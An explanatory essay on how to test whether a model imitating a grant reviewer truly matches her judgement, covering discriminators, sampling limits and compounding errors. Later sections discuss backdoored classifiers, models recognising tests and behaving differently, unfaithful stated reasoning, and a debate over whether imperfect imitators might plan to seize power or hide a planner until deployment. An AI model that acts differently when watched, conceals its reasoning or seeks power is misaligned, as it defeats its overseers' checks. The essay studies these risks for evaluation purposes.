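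A new discriminator, trained from scratch on the model's latest comments, does not start out relying on sentence length or budgets. It can learn whatever differences remain between the two sources, and it might pick up on the universities. It would also recognise any odd outputs that had exploited its predecessor, because they would be among its training examples. GAD's frozen discriminator gave high scores to 1,300-token answers. A replacement trained on those answers would have learned almost at once that the teacher seldom writes at such length.

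Fresh training doesn't remove everything that the old and new discriminators have in common:

- **The information they get.** If the tester removes the university's name from the applications, neither can detect a preference for it.
- **The model they start from.** *DIAL* builds every discriminator on the same 8-billion-parameter language model, so a pattern that this model represents poorly may escape all of them. GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of the student, and RARO's shares the student's parameters throughout. If the student can't tell an adequate control group from an inadequate one, its discriminator may well have the same difficulty.
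- **The examples of the reference.** Every discriminator learns what the reviewer is like from the same decisions. If most of them date from a year when money was short, they will all treat complaints about budgets as typical of her.

The funder can reduce the overlap by building the final discriminator on a different language model, asking the colleague as well, and keeping some of the reviewer's decisions out of all training.

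The funder also has to avoid using the final test repeatedly. Suppose it saves 20 versions of its model, and a fresh discriminator's true accuracy is 60 per cent against every one of them. With 100 trials per version, the lowest of the 20 results will be about 51 per cent on average, purely by chance. A funder that picks that version and reports its score has trained against the test by selection, even if no discriminator ever supplied a reward. It would need another set of the reviewer's decisions, not used for training or for choosing a version, to find out that the discriminator's true accuracy is still 60 per cent.

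## From passing the test to behavioural equivalence

Suppose the funder avoids all of these mistakes, and a fresh discriminator, tested on decisions not used in training, distinguishes the model from the reviewer no better than the agreed margin allows. The funder now wants to give the model a share of next year's applications to review. That requires *behavioural equivalence*, which means that the model would respond as the reviewer would in every situation that matters, whether or not the test included it.

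Getting there from the test result takes five premises:

1. The cases in the test represent all the cases that the model will have to judge.
2. A good average result rules out rare disasters.
3. This discriminator would notice any difference that matters.
4. The model behaves in use as it did in the test.
5. The reviewer has a verdict on every case, so that there is something for the model to match.

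Each of them can be false of a model that passed an honestly run test.

### Rare departures

A discriminator's average accuracy can be close to chance even if the model occasionally makes a serious error. Suppose the model gives the reviewer's verdict on 999 applications out of 1,000 and a verdict she would never give on the other one. Even the best possible discriminator can only guess on the 999, where the verdicts match, so it gets half of those right on average. It always gets the other one right, so its accuracy on a random application is 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1, or 50.05 per cent.

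A tester who only counts right guesses would need nearly 8 million trials to tell that from chance, by the formula used earlier for average differences. Comparing the two verdicts on each application can take far fewer trials, because a single verdict that the reviewer would never give proves a difference. But the sample has to include an application that exposes the difference, and the chance that 1,000 random applications include none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent.

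When a test finds no departures, the *rule of three* gives an approximate upper limit on their true rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so after n random cases without a departure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

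| Random cases, all without a departure | Departure rate could still be | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 departure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Even if the model matched the reviewer's verdicts on 300 new applications, it could still differ from her on 1 per cent of all applications. For a funder that receives 5,000 applications a year, that would be 50 verdicts she would not have given.

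In practice the model won't match her on all 300 cases, because she doesn't always give the same verdict when she judges a case twice. She would have to look at each mismatch again and say whether the model's verdict is one she might have given. If she rejects one of those verdicts, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per cent for 300 cases.

The disagreement rate also doesn't measure what each disagreement costs. Suppose one model disagrees with the reviewer on 5 per cent of applications, all of them borderline, and each disagreement costs the funder £1,000. A second model disagrees on only 0.1 per cent, but in each case it approves a fraudulent £5 million project. The second model is harder to tell from the reviewer, because the best possible accuracy at telling them apart is 50.05 per cent, against 52.5 per cent for the first. But it costs the funder an average of £5,000 per application,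 against £50 for the first.

If the worst possible verdict on an application costs L more than the best one, replacing the reviewer with the model raises the average cost by at most TV × L. So a small total variation distance protects the funder only if L is not too large. The funder can reduce L, for instance by having a person sign off every grant above £100,000.

### Cases chosen on purpose

Random cases show how often the model disagrees with the reviewer. A tester who suspects a particular weakness can find it much faster by choosing cases that test for it. If 1 per cent of applications involve a conflict of interest and the model mishandles one in ten of those, the fault affects 1 application in 1,000. The tester would need about 3,000 random applications for a 95 per cent chance of catching it, but only 29 that involve a conflict of interest.

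If no departures were found in 30 such cases, the departure rate among them would be limited to about 10 per cent, so departures of this kind would affect at most about 0.1 per cent of all applications. A random sample would need about 3,000 applications to give the same limit, but that limit would cover departures of every kind. The funder needs both samples, because chosen cases can only reveal faults that somebody thought to look for.

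The reviewer is probably the best person to suggest difficult cases, because she knows which applications gave her the most trouble and which mistakes would have done the most damage. The tester has to report results on these cases separately, since a model that fails on 10 per cent of them may fail on a far smaller share of ordinary ones.

### Differences that no tester can find

Even a very clever discriminator, free to submit any application it likes, can miss a difference that exists. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can alter a classifier so that no efficient tester with query access to both versions will find even one input on which they differ. Such inputs exist, and whoever made the change can produce them at will.

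The theorem concerns deliberate sabotage and is not evidence that ordinary training hides differences this well. But it refutes the general argument that a difference nobody can find by testing cannot exist. A funder that buys its model from an outside supplier has to ask who trained it and how, because no amount of querying can show that the supplier was honest.

Small differences can also accumulate when the funder replaces its model. Suppose the reviewer has retired, so the tester compares each new version with the previous one. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that if one agent statistically imitates a second, and the second imitates a third, the distance between the first and third is at most the sum of the other two distances. If the best possible discriminator beats chance by only 5 points at each step, it could still beat chance by 25 points, or 75 per cent accuracy, when comparing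 the reviewer with the fifth model. This limit requires further assumptions if the discriminator is limited and varies its questions from pair to pair. The funder should keep some of the reviewer's own decisions and test every version against them.

### Applications unlike the old ones

The test cases come from the past, and the mix of applications can change. Suppose the model's judgement differs from the reviewer's on 1 per cent of applications from experienced researchers and 30 per cent of those from first-time applicants. If first-time applicants make up 2 per cent of the test cases, the overall rate is 1.6 per cent, which may look acceptable. If the funder then opens a scheme for young researchers and first-time applicants become half of the total, the rate rises to 15.5 per cent, even though the model hasn't changed.

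The tester can prepare for this by reporting results separately for each kind of application. That won't help with kinds that didn't exist at the time of the test, such as proposals that use a method invented since then.

Applicants also respond to the model. Suppose it approves any application that claims an independent statistician has checked the design, while the reviewer ignores such claims. If only one past application in 1,000 made the claim, the test would probably miss the problem. Once applicants notice that the claim gets applications approved, many will include it. The rate at which the model departs from the reviewer on a random sample of past cases therefore doesn't predict how often it will do so when people have a reason to look for the exceptions.

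For both reasons, the funder should have the reviewer keep judging a random sample of incoming applications without seeing the model's verdicts. If the sample were a hundred applications a month and the model never departed from the reviewer's verdicts, the upper limit on its departure rate would stay at about 3 per cent for that month's mix of applications.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

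A wrong verdict on one grant application need not affect the next. But if the funder lets the model supervise funded projects, a wrong decision can affect later ones. Suppose the model reads a team's progress report every three months and decides what the team must do next. On reports from projects that the reviewer supervised, it makes the same decision she did 99 per cent of the time.

Once the model is in use, its own decisions affect the reports it gets. As in behavioural cloning, one mistake can put it in a situation that its training didn't cover, and in the worst case it then gets every later decision wrong.

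| Reports per project | Wrong decisions if mistakes don't spread | Wrong decisions if one mistake spoils all later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 |

When the task's length doubles, the middle column doubles and the last column nearly quadruples. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the shortfall from behavioural cloning that grows like the last column, with the square of the task's length.

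*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) relates this growth to the information a discriminator has. Let T be the number of steps and ε the average difference per step that the discriminator can still find.

- If it sees the model's decisions only in situations that the expert reached, the model's total shortfall can grow as εT².
- If it sees the situations that the model itself reached, the shortfall grows at most as εT.
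- If it can also ask the expert what she would do in those situations, the limit is εHT, where H reflects how many steps she would need to recover from a mistake.

A test on the reviewer's old progress reports is the weakest kind. The funder would learn more by letting the model supervise some small projects from start to finish and showing the colleague the complete histories.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that growth can be linear instead of quadratic for imitators that learn by maximising the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. This holds if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator applies one rule at every step, and the expert's rule is among those it can learn. For experts whose choices vary, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The reviewer doesn't always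 repeat her own verdicts, so the less favourable result applies to her.

Language models can also compound their mistakes because they read their own earlier output. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a supplied list, and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Larger models were no better in this respect, but the effect disappeared in models that reason before they answer.

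Later evidence is less reassuring about reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven of them wrong draft solutions to hard problems and told them to check each draft first. On selected questions from a 2024 mathematics contest, one wrong draft cut the accuracy of the small open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52 to 18 per cent. The strongest models lost much less accuracy. Across four sets of contest questions, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro at most 4. A wrong solution to a hard problem may be more misleading than a wrong sum, which would explain why the two papers' results differ.

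A funder has some reason to worry, because it would probably train a fairly small model. If the model sees its previous verdicts on a project, the tester should include histories that contain a bad verdict and check whether the next one gets worse.

### Models that recognise a test

A model could also behave differently in use because it can tell a test from real work. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 language models which were which. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Each company's newest model scored higher than its other models.

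The models respond partly to writing style. In a separate comparison, every judge found conversations written by Claude models more like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real conversations. The published results are partly corrected for this.

A model that can recognise a test may not act on that ability. The benchmark doesn't measure whether behaviour changes, but the researchers cite relevant work. In 2025, the evaluation group Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about whether it was being evaluated in up to a third of runs that tested for scheming. Other researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals that go with recognising a test and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed. This is fairly good evidence that behaviour can depend on recognition, though it doesn't show how often this happens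 without such intervention.

Looking for remarks such as "this seems to be a test" is not a sufficient check for whether a model recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of each of six open models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The AUROC was above 0.7 in each model's best layer, though the prompts also differed in subject, which may have helped. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test prompts contained no remark suggesting that it recognised a test. By contrast, they report that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one frontier model because it mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

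There is no obvious reason why a small model trained only to reproduce the reviewer's verdicts would judge differently in a test. A general-purpose assistant instructed to judge as she does might, for example by being stricter when there are signs that nobody will get any money. Drawing the test from live work largely solves this problem. The model judges every incoming application as usual, and the tester chooses only afterwards which ones the reviewer will judge too, so nothing marks an application as part of the test when the model judges it. The reviewer might still take more care than usual over the ones she gets, so the tester should mix them into her ordinary work.

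### When the reviewer has no verdict

For some applications, the reviewer has given no verdict for the model to match. If she hasn't seen an application, the tester can ask her about it. Swamy and colleagues rely on this when they ask the expert about situations that the model's actions led to. Once she has retired, the best available substitute is a colleague's guess at what she would have said.

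If an application is in a field she doesn't know, she would send it to a specialist. A model that instead gives a confident verdict doesn't match her judgement, even if the verdict is sensible. The tester should therefore allow "refer to someone else" as a verdict and include some applications that call for it.

The model may also work in conditions that no person has experienced. In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), the AI researcher Michael Cohen suggested recording how a group of people respond to whatever appears on a computer, training a model to respond as they would, and running many fast copies of it. One person replied that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. In the grant example, a copy of the reviewer might handle a thousand applications an hour, which she has never done. Her past decisions can't show whether she would stay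 careful at that pace.

Finally, her first verdict may differ from the one she would give after thinking it over. Suppose she changes 10 per cent of her verdicts after a discussion with the panel. A model that always matches her first verdict would then differ from her considered one on 10 per cent of applications. The funder has to choose which verdict the model should match, and it could have her reconsider a sample of applications so that the tester can report how often the model agrees with each. Her considered verdict may also depend on who took part in the discussion.

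### Is a good imitation of a safe person safe?

A poor imitation of a grant reviewer wastes money. Some AI researchers have discussed using imitation where the stakes are much higher, to build a very capable system that is safe because it acts as a safe person would. They disagree about whether imperfect imitation could be dangerous, and the dispute is largely about what a discriminator would detect.

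Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raised the worry in three steps:

1. A flexible model that learns to imitate human decisions, and favours simple explanations, should end up with something close to the process that produces those decisions. That process involves planning.
2. It won't learn the process exactly.
3. So it may plan in a way that doesn't serve human purposes, and such a planner is likely to want things that are useful for almost any goal, which could make it dangerous.

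His example is a person who plans only a limited distance ahead. The imitator might learn to plan without that limit. In the grant case, the reviewer wants to fund good research within this year's budget, and the model might learn to promote good research without that constraint. The reviewer and the model would agree on ordinary applications, so a test on those would not reveal the difference. If the funder later asked for advice on strategy, the model might recommend ways of enlarging the budget that the reviewer would never consider.

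In a later exchange under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger said he thought this error plausible because superhuman planning is presumably simpler to describe than planning with all of a person's limits. A learner that favours simplicity may therefore learn superhuman planning instead. He was far from certain, and his post lists reasons for doubt: small mistakes in imitation might be harmless, and developers might be able to restrict models to types that don't plan.

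Jessica Taylor replied in a comment on Krueger's post that if the person accepts correction from others, so will an imitator that discriminators of a given kind can't distinguish from the person on a given range of situations. If the imitator didn't accept correction, its actions would differ from the person's, and a discriminator could detect the difference. For instance, the person might be able to take over the AI laboratory by force but never does so in the training data, and even a simple discriminator could infer that the person probably wouldn't do so in a new situation.

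Taylor acknowledged that this requires the discriminator to be reliable in new situations, and that some ways of taking control are subtler than violence. For those, she suggested a discriminator that can inspect the imitator's internal states. If the discriminator is at least as capable as the imitator, noticing a harmful plan should be no harder for it than inventing the plan was for the imitator.

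Krueger answered that he didn't expect anyone to have such an idealised discriminator by the time it was needed. He was concerned with the systems that people might build in the coming decades. This is a strong reply to the proposal for handling subtle plans, which depends on reading a model's internal states correctly. It is weaker against the example of violence, where an ordinary discriminator might be enough. But even there, a discriminator that only scores outputs during training can't stop an act that the model first attempts once it is in use. To prevent such an act, someone has to run the discriminator on each proposed action before it takes effect.

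Cohen's objection applies even without a discriminator, because it concerns what the model would learn. He asked Krueger to think of the imitator as weighing explanations of the human data. One explanation is that the person is a superhuman planner who pursues some goal by any means available. For most goals, such a planner would try to gain a great deal of power, which the people in the data don't do, so the imitator would immediately discard that explanation. Human-like planning towards a slightly wrong goal could survive as an explanation, but Cohen didn't consider that catastrophic.

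Krueger called this "a very good argument" but pointed out that neural networks may not learn by weighing complete explanations. They may learn something suddenly and refine it later. A network could learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, with a "dangerous window" in between. That would matter if the network could affect the world during training, or if its developers stopped training too early.

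Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an imitator is unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and easy to tell apart from one. Training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so they think anyone who predicts such an outcome must carefully defend every step that leads to it.

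They also argue that Krueger's worry combines two incompatible ideas of competence: sensible, goal-directed work, which resembles what people do, and taking over the world to ensure success, which resembles nothing in the data. A model capable of taking over the world should be able to tell these apart.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion looks less secure if imitation is measured by an average. A model that behaved exactly like a person in 999,999 situations out of a million and tried to seize power in the other one would still be an excellent imitation on average. They answer that such a model would be needlessly complicated, because it would need one rule for most situations and another for a few special ones. They also consider a hidden planner that acts like the person throughout training and waits for a chance to act differently. During training, the planner's only useful work would be to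 pass on the output of whatever part of the network predicts the person. A constant could do the same, so they expect further training to gradually remove the planner.

Both sides therefore appeal to simplicity. Krueger says that unlimited planning is simpler than human planning, while Cohen and Hutter say that human behaviour throughout is simpler than human behaviour with exceptions. These claims could both be true, since a network might find unlimited planning early in training and later settle on human behaviour throughout. In that case the main question is how long that early period lasts and what the model can do during it, and none of them offers experiments on that.

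Cohen and Hutter's conclusion covers only models that learn by predicting what people do. In their closing section, they contrast these models with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term. Such agents are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible, and Cohen and Hutter consider them a serious danger. A model that learns by reinforcement from a discriminator's score is difficult to place in either group. It is rewarded for resembling a person, but the experiment with the frozen discriminator showed that a model can earn that reward while becoming less like its reference.

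## Same verdicts, different process

Suppose the model gives the same verdict as the reviewer on every application anyone shows it. She reaches her verdicts by working through the design of the trial, while the model uses something else that leads to the same answers. Whether it has learned her judgement depends on whether "judgement" covers only the verdicts or also what produces them. Philosophers have had much the same argument about intelligence.

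### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagines a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up stored replies. His argument runs as follows:

1. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that people can type in an hour.
2. A large enough team could therefore, in principle, list every hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible.
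3. A machine could store this list. After each remark, it would find a conversation that begins like the current one and type the next line.
4. The machine would then reply sensibly to anything an interrogator might type within the hour, including questions that nobody ever asks it.
5. But it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the team thought of every reply in advance.
6. So even the capacity to reply sensibly to every possible remark is not enough for intelligence. It also matters how a system produces its replies.

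Block calls this conclusion *psychologism*. It rules out only some processes, such as looking everything up, and doesn't require all intelligent beings to think alike. If friendly Martians behaved as people do but processed information differently, he would still call them intelligent.

Block suggests that the team might store the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. A similar machine could imitate the grant reviewer. Suppose the application form has twenty yes-or-no boxes, which can be filled in 1,048,576 ways. If she somehow decided every possible application, a table of her decisions would match her on all of them, and no discriminator could tell its verdicts from hers. On Block's view, the table still wouldn't have learned to judge. He compares such cases to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, which makes his moves brilliant but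 gives no evidence that he can play.

### The machine is too big to build

Block estimates that an hour's conversation would require around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts his point and asks what a tester can conclude in the actual universe. English carries about five bits of information per word, so the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Even on a very generous estimate of how much information the universe can hold, a complete table would not fit in it once conversations exceeded about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. In a follow-up, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber adds that the machine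 also needs time to fetch each stored reply, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density, the limit is less than six seconds.

A much smaller table could still pass if it happened to contain the questions that came up. Shieber argues that this is extremely unlikely when the tester picks questions at random from all the possible ones. If a system can handle at most half of them, the chance that it handles more than 75 out of a random 100 is below 1 in 500, and that chance shrinks exponentially as the tester asks more questions.

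The size argument works at least as well for grants. By the same estimate, a 2,000-word application carries about 10,000 bits, so there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible applications. The funder's model can't store a verdict for each, so if it matches the reviewer on new ones, it must be using something more general than a list.

But what the model has learned may be nothing like her standards. Shieber's reply rules out pure memorising but not shortcuts, since a rule such as "approve large universities" takes almost no space to store. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that a lookup program must be exhaustive to count as a counterexample, and can't rest on a vaguely imagined set of tricks. That is a fair demand in an argument about intelligence, but the funder has to worry about a trick that works on most applications.

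The random choice of questions matters too. Shieber points out that a tester who sticks to topics the machine can handle will produce a transcript that looks convincing to outsiders but shows nothing about the machine's general ability. A supplier could demonstrate its grant model only on applications it handles well, so the funder should pick the applications itself.

Block also describes machines that don't need a giant table, such as a computer that imitates you by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He thinks this computer wouldn't be intelligent either, which is much harder to accept than the claim about the table. Shieber reports that Block later said he had gone too far in a related passage about a robot that works from a description of a person's psychology. In the grant case, almost any view would count a model that accurately simulated how the reviewer decides as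 having learned her judgement.

### The reply that nothing more is at stake

A behaviourist would say that matching behaviour in every possible situation settles the question. Shieber illustrates the disagreement with two comparisons. Intelligence might be like a cold, whose symptoms someone can fake without having the germ, or like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he is only faking fluency, because fluency consists of speaking like that.

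Judgement seems closer to Italian, at least for the funder's purposes. If the model would give the reviewer's verdict on every possible application, a funder that only wanted her verdicts would lose nothing by using it. Applicants might still feel entitled to have a person weigh their proposals, but that complaint concerns what the funder owes them rather than what the model has learned.

The reply depends on the words "every possible", though. Block allows his opponent complete knowledge of what the machine would do, but a tester has only a sample of the model's verdicts, and evidence about the process helps to predict the rest. If a developer discovered that the model ignores all the information about the control group in an application, the funder could expect wrong verdicts on badly designed trials before seeing any. So even someone who thinks that judgement is nothing more than verdicts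 has a reason to care how the model reaches them.

### The Process Turing Test

The reviewer's process might show in the order she reads the sections, how often she returns to the budget, or whether she becomes stricter after finding a mistake. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) measured features like these in people and language models. They call their method a *Process Turing Test*.

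The researchers used 30 tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, each with at most ten trials and taking under a minute. They collected data from 97 people and from 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models received screenshots of the web pages that people saw and responded with an action, such as a place to click. The researchers recorded one measure of performance for each task, such as accuracy or points, and several process features. In a card game, for example, these features included how often a player chose the same deck again after a win and switched decks after a loss.

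On 13 of the 30 tasks, the models' performance did not differ significantly from people's. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell human runs from model runs and scored the classifiers by AUC (also called AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| What the classifier used | Mean AUC, 13 matched tasks | Mean AUC, other 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Performance alone | 0.55 | 0.80 |
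| Process features | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The 0.55 is expected, because these tasks are by definition the ones on which performance hardly differed. The 0.88 is more interesting. On the image puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, for instance, people and models scored about equally well but clicked the tiles in a different order.

"Process" here still means behaviour, recorded in more detail. Nobody looked inside the models, and a large enough lookup table could reproduce the click sequences as well as the answers, so the experiment doesn't settle the dispute between Block and the behaviourists. Some of the "process" features are also hard to distinguish from performance. In a task about predicting the next item in a sequence, they are all accuracies at different difficulty levels, or the slope between them.

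Some of the difference may come from the set-up. The models worked from still screenshots, which the researchers recognise as a handicap on tasks with moving images. In a task where participants could turn over tiles before choosing between two rows, people were told they would lose points for each tile they turned over, but the printed prompt for the models doesn't mention a penalty. A model that turned over more tiles might have done so because its instructions were different.

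All the participants came from one online pool, and Rmus and colleagues accept that "human-like" can only mean "like this sample". Three of the four researchers work for a company called Proof of Human, which presumably has a commercial interest in telling people from machines.

### What training on human choices changed

A developer could try to close the gap by training a model on what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe the most ambitious attempt in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychological experiments, and called the resulting model Centaur.

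For people whose choices it hadn't trained on, Centaur gave a typical choice a probability of about 64 per cent (an average log-likelihood of −0.44). The figure was 56 per cent (−0.58) for Llama without the extra training and 57 per cent (−0.56) for specialised psychological models. Centaur also predicted people's choices well when an experiment replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets.

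Rmus and colleagues compared Centaur with models they had trained themselves, on the card game, the tile task and a card-sorting task. (They left out the other 27 because Centaur can only handle text in a structured format.) They used two kinds of training:

- **On actions.** The model learns to predict what a person did at each step.
- **On process features.** The model also gets a penalty when its overall pattern departs from the human average. Suppose people return to the same deck on half of their turns, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the model does so on 30 per cent. It is one standard deviation off, and the penalty is the square of that, 1. At 10 per cent the penalty would be 4.

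In the table, distance is the average gap between the model and people on the process features, in standard deviations. The other columns show how often a classifier classified a run as human. The figures for the two kinds of training are averages over five models of different sizes.

| Model | Distance from people | Taken for human | Judged on features left out of training | Judged on a different task |
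|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three models without extra training | 1.07 to 1.65 | 0 to 8% | – | – |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% | 43% | – |
| Trained on actions | 0.40 | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Trained on process features | 0.22 | 66% | 39% | 20% |

Imitating actions brought the models much closer to the human pattern, and training on the pattern itself brought them even closer. But that extra gain fell from 24 percentage points to 5 when the classifier used other features of the same task, and to 3 on a different task.

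These percentages depend heavily on the classifier, which had learned to separate people from eight models that had received none of this training. A new classifier fitted to data that included the trained models might have detected far more of them. The largest process-trained model passed as human in 90.5 per cent of runs, even though its average distance from people was 0.40. One action-trained model was closer to people, at 0.25, but passed in only 47.5 per cent of runs.

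The results suggest that the models had learned a pattern in people's choices but not the process that produces it. A person who loses money on a deck may leave it because she has lowered her estimate of its value. A model can learn to leave a deck after 60 per cent of losses without estimating the value of any deck. Their choices look alike in that game, but in a new one the person can form new estimates, while the model's 60 per cent rule is useless.

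Other explanations are possible. Each model trained only briefly, on about 50 people. Across the full set of tasks, the features of one task were also only weakly related to those of another, so there may have been little for a model to carry over. Still, if the funder trains its model to mention sample size as often as the reviewer does, it should be wary of counting the match as evidence that the model weighs sample size as she does.

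### Predicting a person and acting alone

Centaur's accuracy also depends on being given the person's earlier choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between predicting a person's next choice, given her earlier ones, and producing a whole series of choices without them. An example would be a game with two slot machines in which the better one becomes the worse one halfway through. A program that always repeats the player's last choice would be right most of the time, because people mostly stay with one machine, but it would never switch if it played by itself.

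When Centaur played a game of this kind alone, it adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs it never adapted. The game resembled one in its training data, and Centaur had predicted choices better than plain Llama, though those choices came from a standard learning model rather than from people. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people did.

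In another game, Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur, playing alone, scored about as well as people and explored to a similar degree. But when Namazova and colleagues looked at how the share of good choices changed with the number of turns left, Centaur did not reproduce the human pattern. A model can therefore match people's totals while playing differently.

The funder could make the same mistake. If the model's input includes the reviewer's earlier verdicts from the same round, it may base its next prediction partly on the fact that she has just rejected five applications in a row. When the model judges a round without her, the only earlier verdicts available are its own.

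Others object to calling Centaur a model of the mind at all. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it proposes no mechanisms of cognition and that the same method could fit behaviour from any source, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) concludes from a two-step decision task that Centaur resembles people in its outputs but departs considerably from the constraints set by theories of human learning. Binz and colleagues, however, report that Centaur's internal activity matched human brain activity better after the training, which had used only choices. That is some evidence that the resemblance goes beyond outputs, though two systems can represent the same information and use it differently.

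### Stated reasons as evidence

The reviewer and the model each write a line or two of reasons with every verdict. Even if both write that the control group is too small, they may have decided in different ways, because a stated reason is another output and may not describe what led to the verdict.

People can get their own reasons wrong. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

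Language models do something similar. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5 often misdescribed the cues behind its own guesses in a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues.

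The funder can test the model's reasons by changing the applications. Suppose the model rejected 100 applications, giving too small a control group as the reason. The funder makes two copies of each, one with a larger control group and one from a more famous university. If the model approves 5 of the first set and 60 of the second, the size of the control group was mostly not why it rejected them. The low number in the first set wouldn't prove this alone, because an application can have two faults that are each enough for rejection, and fixing one leaves the other.

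The same test is harder to run on the reviewer because she would recognise the copies. The tester could instead give her just one version of each application and compare her approval rates across the versions.

The reasons she gives may not be her real ones. Suppose she writes that a team "lacks experience" but is really reacting to clumsy prose. A model trained on her decisions might learn to reject clumsy prose and give inexperience as the reason. It would then match her verdicts, her stated reasons and her process, and its explanations would be as wrong as hers. A model that followed her stated reason and checked the team's experience would be a worse copy, though the funder might well prefer it.

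### When the process matters

The funder can ignore the process for some tasks. Suppose the model only checks eligibility from a form with six yes-or-no questions. There are 64 possible forms, and if each has come up dozens of times, the funder can compare the model's answer with the reviewer's on every one. Block's table would be good enough for this job. Namazova and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaFold. Chemists can use its predictions of protein shapes even though it doesn't model how proteins fold.

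The process matters when the model has to judge cases that the test did not cover. Suppose a reviewer approves applicants who have run a pilot study, but the model approves applicants from large universities. The two could agree on 95 per cent of past applications. If the funder then opened a scheme for small colleges that have already run a pilot, the model would turn down nearly everyone. The funder could not predict this from the model's past score, so it would have to find out what the model responds to before opening the scheme.
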